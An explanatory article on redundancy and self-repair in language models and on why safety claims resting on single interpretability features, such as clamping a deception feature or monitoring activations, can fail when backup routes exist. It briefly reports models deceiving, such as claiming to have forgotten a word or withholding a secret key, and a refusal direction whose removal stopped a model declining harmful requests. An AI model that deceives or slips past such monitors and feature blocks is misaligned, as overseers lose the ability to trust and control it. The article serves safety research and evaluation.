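# Redundancy and self-repair in neural networks, and what they mean for safety claims about single features

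## What a single-feature safety claim says and how it is tested

Redundancy in a neural network means that more than one part of the network can do the same job. Self-repair means that after someone removes a part, later parts change their output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers have measured both in language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Both affect a kind of safety argument from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. In this kind of argument, people infer what a model will or will not do from the state of a single feature, a property that the model represents in its internal numbers.

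Suppose a developer finds a feature that becomes active when a model deceives its user. The developer clamps the feature, holding it at zero whenever the model runs, and concludes that the model will not deceive anyone. This conclusion follows only if the model has no other route to deception, where a route is any chain of computation inside the model that can produce the behaviour. If a second route exists, the clamped model can still deceive, and the feature will stay at zero while it does.

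*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives nearly this case as an example of false confidence. In the example, a report concludes that the circuit for deception is gone, but a backup pathway emerged after the removal. The survey also lists verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. So these methods ought to supply the premise that the developer left out. Whether they can depends on what a feature is and on what happens when someone removes one.

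### Where a feature sits in a language model

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Between input and output the model keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

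vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads that run in parallel. Heads carry information between positions. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads bring "Mary" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in them. Every head and every MLP layer adds to the same vector, so a researcher can examine how much each one contributed to the final vector, and a late layer can add what an early layer failed to add.

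A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations. Researchers measure how far an activation extends along the direction and read that number as the strength of some property, such as how French a passage is. The idea that properties correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

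Individual entries of the vector rarely serve as features, since one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. With *h* for the activation, *d* for the directions in the dictionary and *z* for how strongly each is active:

*h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + residual

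Training pushes most of the *z* values to zero, so only a few items describe any one token. Researchers label an item by looking at the texts on which it is active. "A feature" usually means one such item or one direction found by other means. The last term, the SAE reconstruction residual, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce.

Clamping changes one term of this sum. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for steering models towards chosen concepts, gives the standard formula: encode the activation, replace the chosen feature's strength *z* with a target value *c*, decode, and add the residual back. The other terms cancel, so the net change to the activation is (*c* − *z*)*d*. Clamping a deception feature to zero therefore removes only that feature's contribution. Whatever the SAE assigned to other items or left in the residual passes to the next layer unchanged.

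### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output while the model runs and observing the effect. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Since a component may never output zeros in normal operation, some researchers prefer mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over many texts and so removes only what is specific to the current text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, which is realistic but noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts. The outcome varied a good deal between replacements, but on average the ablated layer's contribution dropped to about zero.

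The choice between zeros and averages may matter less than expected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested both on circuits made of whole components and found that the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.97. The comparison did not include resample ablation or single SAE features.

A more consequential choice is whether the rest of the network can respond to the ablation. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when all later components are held at their old values. The total effect is the change when later components can respond. The following example extends a toy network that McGrath and colleagues use to illustrate the difference. An early component *x* adds 3 to the output, and a later component adds an amount that depends on *x*. The ablation sets *x* to 0.

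| What the later component does | Output before | Output after | Direct effect of removing *x* | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0 whatever happens | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Adds as much as *x* does | 6 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Adds 0, but 2 if *x* is missing | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Adds 0, but 3 if *x* is missing | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The direct effect is the same in every row, while the total effect ranges from −6 to 0. Self-repair is the part of the direct effect that later components make up for, which is 2 out of 3 in the third row and all of it in the fourth.

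In a language model of 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect predicted. One would expect the pattern in the second row instead, because removing a component should also harm whatever depended on it. Part of the reason for the smaller damage was that a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed, which they named the hydra effect.

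A small total effect is therefore ambiguous. The component may have done nothing, or it may have done a good deal and other components compensated for its loss. Only the direct effect distinguishes these cases. For a safety claim, though, the total effect is the relevant measure, because the later layers of a deployed model can change in response.

### Correlate, handle and bottleneck

"A feature linked to deception" can mean three different things. The feature may correlate with deception, meaning it is active when the model deceives, though later layers might not use it. It may be a causal handle, meaning that changing it changes the model's behaviour. Or it may be a complete bottleneck, meaning that every route to deception passes through it, so blocking it blocks deception. The developer in the opening example needs a feature of this third kind.

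*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows in a small experiment that a model can keep a behavior after losing features that influence it. The model was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and the task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. An SAE trained on the residual stream at the last position yielded features that each responded strongly to one particular name. Judged by correlation, they looked excellent. Ablating one reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 logits, compared with the intact model's average margin of 3.73 for the right name over the wrong one. But with fifteen of the features ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts.

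The fifteen features together accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary, so the rest of the vector could easily still encode the name. The more exclusively a feature responded to one name, the smaller the effect of ablating it tended to be (a correlation of −0.56), so picking the feature with the cleanest label is a poor way to find one with a strong effect. Munigety holds that this middle condition, causal but not necessary, is typical of real language models. One task on one small model shows that the condition occurs, but cannot establish that it is typical.

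More than one feature can affect whether a model deceives. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked to "forget" a word, the model claimed to have done so, which its architecture does not allow. When the experimenters clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. In both cases the experimenters turned a feature up, so the results show two ways to make the model answer honestly on one prompt. They do not show how turning either feature, or any other, down to zero would affect deception.

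*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what an MLP layer computes, to study prompts where the model either revealed a secret key or withheld it. It raised or lowered features by five times their activation and found 112 that flipped the outcome. A change that large can flip an answer for crude reasons, so some of the 112 may control the outcome only in a weak sense. Still, a developer who found one of these features and stopped looking would have had no grounds for calling it the only one.

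Researchers often put numbers on this with two scores. As Barez and colleagues define them, necessity is the share of a model's performance on some behaviour that disappears when one ablates the part in question, and sufficiency is the share that remains when one ablates everything else:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part ÷ performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = performance with only the part ÷ performance of the intact model

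In a redundant network, one should expect a handle to score high on sufficiency and close to zero on necessity. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports this combination for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. With eight directions for each of three modes of sycophancy, sufficiency was 0.86, 0.98 and 0.40, while necessity stayed below 0.07 for all three. The necessity figures need careful interpretation because the paper doesn't use the formula above. It defines necessity as the shift in the model's next-token predictions after removing the directions, relative to the shift after zeroing a whole layer. Zeroing a layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so almost any small set of directions would look unnecessary on this scale.

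Whether a feature is found to be necessary also depends partly on how the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested features that are each tied to a single token, across eight model-SAE pairs. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit of its token in every pair. But in one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the token tended to keep roughly the same rank among the candidates, which the study classes as local redundancy.

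Even a necessity score of 1 would not show that a feature is a complete bottleneck, because the score is an average over test inputs, and another feature might compensate on other inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that ablation suggests necessity only on a distribution of inputs, and that steering (pushing a feature up or down) suggests sufficiency only in a context. Steering can also bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature.

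Experts do not always separate the two readings. In earlier work on refusal, researchers suppressed one direction in a chat model, and the model stopped declining harmful requests. Munigety takes this work to imply that safety training can leave a single causal bottleneck. In Barez and colleagues' more cautious reading, a direction can steer refusal without being the only structure behind it.

A single-feature safety claim needs to define the behaviour as precisely as the feature. In the Claude experiment, deception meant claiming to have forgotten a word, and in the transcoder study it meant withholding a key. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which used an 82-million-parameter model, counted it as deception when the model answered falsely to a prompt that called for a false statement, though many people would call that following instructions. A bottleneck for any one of these behaviours would be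 a real discovery, but it would not yet be a bottleneck for the kind of deception that worries regulators.

### Three kinds of claim, and the safety case

Safety claims about single features come in three forms. One is the blocking claim that a harmful behaviour cannot occur because its feature has been removed or is kept inactive. This is true only if the feature is a complete bottleneck, meaning the network has no other way to produce the behaviour.

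A safeguard claim, by contrast, is that a protective behaviour will occur because its feature is intact. For example, a company might retrain a chat model on its own documents. An auditor then checks the refusal direction, which is estimated from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The auditor finds that the direction still separates the two kinds of request and infers that the model will keep refusing the harmful ones. This argument depends on the feature being enough to cause refusal in the retrained model, on the requests that users will actually make.

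A monitoring claim is the inference that a behaviour is absent when its feature is inactive. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that breaks a model's activations into SAE features as the model writes, and halts the output if features for explosives begin to drive features for potassium nitrate. If the monitor raises no alarm, people infer that the model is not explaining how to build a bomb. That inference requires that the behaviour never occurs without the feature. The feature does not have to cause anything, so a correlate can serve if it is reliable enough. Munigety found that when the prompts changed, the name features could keep firing much as before while their causal effects weakened substantially. A feature in that state might still be adequate for monitoring a behaviour, even if it could no longer be used to block it.

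Claims of all three kinds can appear in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts the definition from safety engineering, in which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and a safety case is supposed to accompany a system from early development until it goes out of service. Clymer and colleagues proposed the method for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The top-level claim covers the whole system in its stated use and is supported by narrower claims, which are in turn supported by evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as a separate class alongside behavioural tests, comparisons with a baseline,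 expert judgement and records from operation.

A result about one feature, such as "We clamped this feature and saw no deception on these prompts", belongs on that lowest level, as evidence. "The model will not deceive its operators" is a higher-level claim, and inferring it from that result assumes that no other route to deception exists. A well-made case states this assumption as a separate claim, with its own evidence. Barez and colleagues ask for similar discipline in reporting. They say a team should state what fraction of the computation it examined. If it searched only the components with the top tenth of attribution scores, it should report finding no deception circuit among those, rather than write that none exists.

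## Backup heads and the hydra effect: how much of a removed component is restored

In 2022, one of the most detailed studies of a language model at the time contradicted the assumption that a behaviour has no other route. The task it examined was unrelated to safety.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model could get this right by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does roughly this. They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56,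 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the explanation uses 26 of them. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where three "name-mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. There was good evidence that the name movers do this. To measure a head's direct effect, the researchers swapped in its output from a sentence with different names and held the other heads fixed. The three name movers had the largest positive effects. In a separate test, the name that a name mover read was among its five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

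Wang and colleagues then ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any copies. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%.

When they measured direct effects again in the ablated model, other heads now supplied the name. They picked out eight, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name-mover heads. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names about equally, one favours the wrong name, and one follows the subject of the sentence. Two other heads, which push against the right name in the intact model, pushed less after the ablation, and one began to support it.

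Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Their sentences gave a lower starting margin, 2.57, and setting the same three heads to zero reduced it to 2.29, a loss of 0.28. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11 logits, which is about four times the remaining loss. The gain grew step by step as they removed more of the three main heads, while randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

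To test whether the backup heads' increased contribution keeps the margin up, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again and froze the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had gained, so something else probably made up for part of the difference. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

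The list of backups is also unlikely to be complete. Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the resulting margins. The margins agreed well for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. In those cases, the circuit did not capture everything the whole model did, even with the backups included.

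Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Training this way favors networks that still work when a part is missing.

### The hydra effect in a model of 7 billion parameters

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each cut off before its last part, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured only the logit of the token to which the intact model assigned the highest probability.

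"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and the total effect by resample ablation. The total effect was mostly smaller than the direct effect, and the two correlated poorly except in late layers.

To find out where the missing damage went, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of each layer before and after an ablation. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute much more. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been pushing the top token down also pushed less, which raised its logit too. McGrath and colleagues call these first examples largely anecdotal, so they repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt and added up the response:

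compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

They then fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the direct effect of the ablated layer. The variance explained peaked at 92%, at attention layer 23, but this measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large it is. The slope measures the fraction of the direct effect that is restored, and it was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, about 70% of the lost logit was restored. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would lower the final logit by about 0.6.

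At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that stopped suppressing the token. The 92% therefore does not measure the hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later attention layer contributes more. Attention layers played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

The 70% figure also doesn't hold across the whole network. Ablating the earliest layers did great damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because they mainly provide input to later layers. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

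Since this model had no dropout of any kind, dropout cannot be the general explanation. It may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. As another explanation, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break parts of a network, and that a network that tolerates this would learn better.

McGrath and colleagues found that layer 20 restored part of a logit, but their experiment doesn't establish whether it also restored the features that layer 18 would have supplied to later layers, which matters for claims about features. They say that separating these possibilities would take experiments with several ablations at once.

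### Single heads on ordinary text

Names and factual statements are narrow kinds of text, and removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on text from The Pile, a large general collection. They used one million tokens for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters that had been trained on this collection, and for the other Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models. For others, such as Llama-7B, they used fewer. Their definition is a subtraction:

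self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

The logit here is that of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation with unrelated text, which usually brings the head's direct effect close to zero. Suppose that a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Its removal changes the direct effect by −0.5, and without any response the logit would fall by the same amount. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then

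self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

so the rest of the network made up for 0.3 of the 0.5, or 60%. The formula covers other outcomes as well. If the logit rose by 0.1 after the removal, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head had contributed. If it fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this last case downstream breakage, since later components that relied on the head now perform worse.

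Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of different sizes and families. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda compared models by averaging over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was partial on average, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable loss. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Later layers therefore can't account for all of the repair, and the remaining candidate is the final normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the model computes its logits.

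Repair varies widely around these averages. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for heads in Pythia-410M, the same head was hardly repaired on some tokens and more than fully repaired on others, where the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. One head had large direct effects on many tokens, but these effects had no clear relation to the damage from removing it, which suggests that its repair may be nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data. This is compatible with the figure from Chinchilla, which describes the average response to removing whole layers on factual prompts.

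They also showed that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes move names on ordinary text while the main name movers are intact. These heads are therefore working parts whose abilities overlap with those of the name movers, and they look like spares only on the IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues had already thought that training was unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but they expected researchers to find more redundancy when studying only a narrow range of inputs.

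Rushing and Nanda report that two types of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, seemed to be exceptions that were not repaired. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. An induction head uses that record to continue a repeated pattern. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, it predicts "B" after the next "A". Rushing and Nanda present the finding as anecdotal, and suggest that a model may have heads dedicated to such basic tasks because nearly every text requires them. Their measure is also poorly suited to previous-token heads, because it tracks the repair of direct effects and these heads work mainly by supplying information to other heads. They describe the focus on direct effects as a strong limitation.

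Later work makes it unsafe to assume that induction has no backup. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes ablating five induction heads, then the rest of the large group of connected heads they belonged to, then the whole group. The loss from ablating the whole group did not equal the sum of the losses from ablating its two parts, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy. It repeats the test on six models from three families. Redundancy of this kind does not require self-repair. If two heads each supply enough for the right answer, removing either one has little effect on performance, even though the other does not change.

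### Replications on later models

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 established the idea, but on models that are now old and mostly small. Gong and colleagues tested it in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They removed a set of main induction heads from each model and looked for other heads that became more important. In all eight models, adding those heads to the description of the circuit captured more of the behaviour than adding the same number of random heads. The selected heads beat a harder comparison, the model's own next-strongest induction heads, in only five of the eight. The newest models tested include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with at most 9 billion parameters, and none of them came out in 2026.

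*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten retrieval heads, which fetch needed information from earlier in the text, in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of its family. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits. About half of this, 0.51, came from remaining components that contributed more to the right answer, the kind of response McGrath and colleagues had described. Another 0.32 came from the release of suppression already present in the intact model.

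How much of this compensation is a response to damage is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent response comes from components that were already opposing the removed one. On this view, an ablation removes both a component's effect and the opposition to it. This changes the explanation for the compensation but not the measured losses.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found repair after damage milder than ablation. This matters because, as McGrath and colleagues noted, models never undergo ablation in normal use, so the compensation might occur only in experiments. In Pythia-410M, the weights of selected retrieval heads were stored at only 4 bits each. This compression, called quantisation, is commonly used to make models cheaper to run. The heads stayed active but contributed less, and at every setting the output held up better than their reduced contribution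 predicted. The compression was deliberately crude, so the result does not show how much repair occurs under the careful compression that companies use.

It is still unclear whether repair is stronger or weaker in the much larger models now in commercial use. The recent studies mostly apply new methods to older open models, and the largest model discussed here has 9 billion parameters.

### What a single ablation can show

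Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the margin by only 5% or 11%, depending on the study, even though these heads are the main source of the right name in the intact model. A small effect from one ablation therefore does not show that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The model still did the IOI task well when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the layers after the first together. Testing the layers only one at a time would have suggested that nearly all of them were dispensable.

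Rushing and Nanda partly answer the worry that self-repair makes ablation useless. People searching for a circuit need only separate the components that matter from those that don't, and components differ enormously in importance. If one component contributes 2 logits and the network makes up for 70% of it, removing that component still lowers the logit by 0.6. That is twelve times the effect of removing a component that contributes 0.05 logits, with no repair. McGrath and colleagues likewise note that compensation is usually below 100%, so ablation still gives some signal.

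This answer is convincing for average behaviour on ordinary text. But Rushing and Nanda caution that repair can be complete or can overshoot on a narrow set of inputs, and that components of middling importance may be misclassified. Safety tests often use narrow sets of inputs, such as prompts that invite one kind of deception.

The answer also applies only to finding important parts, which a researcher can do with the 30% of the effect that remains visible. A developer who wants to block a behaviour still has to worry about the 70% that came back, because it may be enough for the behaviour to continue.

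A larger ablation is not always safer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ranked the components behind a model's prediction and removed the top one, then the top two, and so on. For 11 to 28% of predictions, a larger removal restored the original prediction after a smaller one had changed it. This happened in all four architectures tested, and the paper attributes it to self-repair. If features behave in the same way, a developer who blocks a behaviour by clamping three features would have to test again after clamping a fourth.

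## What produces the compensation

Several processes can compensate for a removed component, and they have different implications for anyone trying to block a behaviour. A rescaling step can strengthen the outputs that the remaining components still promote. A head that counteracted the removed component can stop doing so, which restores only what it used to subtract. A head that takes over the removed component's function could in principle restore its full effect.

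### Rescaling before the output

The repair that Rushing and Nanda saw even in a model's last layer pointed to the final normalisation step. This step divides the vector by a number S, proportional to the vector's length, before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive this formula:

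change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so 0.29 has been repaired, although no other component has changed its output. A 2% change in length has such a large effect because it scales the whole logit, and one head supplies only a small part of that.

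The vector tends to get shorter because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. Ablating one of them removes a contribution that points the same way as the rest, and a replacement from unrelated text rarely points that way. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In another hand-picked head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

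Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against treating this figure as more than evidence that the mechanism matters. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the raw shares were often extreme. On many tokens the rescaling exceeded the head's entire direct effect and was counted as 100%, so the average may partly reflect this happening on 30% of the tokens. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is smaller than the direct effect whenever the repair is incomplete. In the GPT-2 XL experiment from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, normalisation supplied only about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

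Repair by the final normalisation should worry a developer less than the other kinds. The normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from a fixed offset, so it hardly affects which token ranks first. If an ablation has pushed a harmful answer out of first place, the rescaling makes the model more confident in whatever replaced it.

### Opposition that ends with its target

Some later components counteract earlier ones. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. The usual definition counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

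McGrath and colleagues had already found that whole MLP layers suppress the top token less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. The neuron that repaired the most on each token had usually been suppressing the correct answer, and it did so less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call the suppression erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. Measurements of the whole layer would have missed the neuron's suppression, because the layer as a whole nearly always supported the answer.

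A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary by prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so a developer could not remove this kind of compensation by deleting a short, fixed list of neurons. About 40% of the neurons in a last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure is only part of what happens there.

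Attention heads can do the same thing. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two that push against the right name in the IOI task. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* summarises their result, the head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, a behaviour called copy suppression. The head uses the name movers' output to find its target. Without that output, it attends about equally to both names.

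This kind of release is limited, because a head that stops subtracting can restore only as much as it had subtracted. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lowered the intact model's margin by 0.41 logits, and ablating ten retrieval heads released 0.32 logits of that. Researchers can measure the 0.41 before ablating anything, so they can know in advance the most that release alone could restore.

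### Counterweights and the size of the dose

The central claim of *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is that self-repair in general works by release, with components easing off rather than switching on. Ordinary ablation cannot test this well because it compares only two states of the network, and both mechanisms can produce the same rise between them. The paper therefore changes the removed signal in steps and tracks how later components respond.

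Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The measure was the logit for the right verdict minus the logit for the wrong one. In each model, the team identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements.

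They then set the core neurons to chosen values and expressed each setting as a dose:

λ = 2 × (*m* − *v*) ÷ Δ

Here *v* is the value they set, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is its normal value on the partner minus its normal value on the statement. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so *m* is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0 and removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 1 gives a dose of −1 and inserts the false statement's signal.

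Zero ablation of the same neuron would be a dose of −1.5. It would replace the signal for "true" with a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. Mean ablation and resample ablation are doses too. The experimenter doesn't choose the size of the dose in any of these methods, because it depends on the neuron's usual values and varies from prompt to prompt. Two ablation studies of the same component can therefore report different amounts of compensation simply because they gave different doses.

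For each later component, the team measured its contribution E at every dose. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed correspondingly there, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of +1 and −1, the results lay close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and so contributes less as that signal weakens.

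One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the intact model, where λ is +1, the line gives it a contribution of −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at the neutral dose and about zero at full inversion. If an ablation gave the neutral dose, a researcher would measure a gain of 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron compensates for the core. On the team's reading, the neuron responds to the core as it always does, and its contribution rises because there is less to oppose.

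Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted measurements at +½ and −½, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave better predictions, so the response is smooth and nearly straight, but the data do not establish that it is exactly linear. Leading counterweights responded the same way in the models before instruction tuning, which suggests that they come from the original training on text.

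The core was important but not a bottleneck. Setting it to the partner's values removed only 53 to 57% of the margin, so on average all four models still gave the right verdict while their core neurons carried the signal for the wrong one.

The team checked one prominent counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This does not conflict with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, since deleting a component tends to shorten the vector, whereas replacing its value need not. The team says that its bound does not apply to deletion.

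The team also tried the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They dosed two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, about seven times the next steepest. Two of the three exceptions were backup heads with slopes indistinguishable from zero. The third, the other head that pushes against the right name, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the team dosed the copy-suppression head along with the name movers.

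The evidence for the law is narrower than the claim. It comes from IOI and one true/false task with a one-word answer. In the true/false task, the team chose components whose output weights clearly promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong", so the 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about components whose output weights are harder to interpret. The law also holds only while the core stays within the range of values it takes on natural inputs. Outside that range, the responses level off. Ablations often go outside it. For example, mean ablation put one of the two name movers outside the range on 40% of the sentence pairs.

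### Later heads that still see an unfinished task

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which they describe as speculative. On this view, the vector each component receives is a draft of the final output, and many components reduce its remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied. The first head able to copy names does so and writes a second signal that the name has been copied. Ablating that head leaves the first signal in the vector without the second, so a later head that can copy names does so instead.

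Other researchers had found that support for the correct token usually builds over many layers, so a model can still be fairly accurate without its last layer. This fits the idea that layers gradually refine a prediction. Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that change their output when a task is already complete. They ran the model again with a head's own output added to its input. In GPT-2 Medium, one head then contributed less, and its contribution fell further as they added more of the output. Such heads may be writing the signal that the task is complete. But other heads contributed more in the same test, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

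In a more direct test on GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda took the vector that the name movers read and gave it to the later backup heads, which then began to move names. So both groups respond to the same signal, and the output of the name movers seems to normally suppress the backups. But the test also skips all the layers in between, so something else in those layers could be suppressing them.

The evidence suggests that the hypothesis applies to some heads and tasks at most. Induction and previous-token heads do not appear to be repaired, and some heads in the IOI circuit only pass information to the name movers. This kind of work has to happen at a particular point in a chain, so later heads cannot easily take it over. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such tasks may be too inefficient to spread across many heads.

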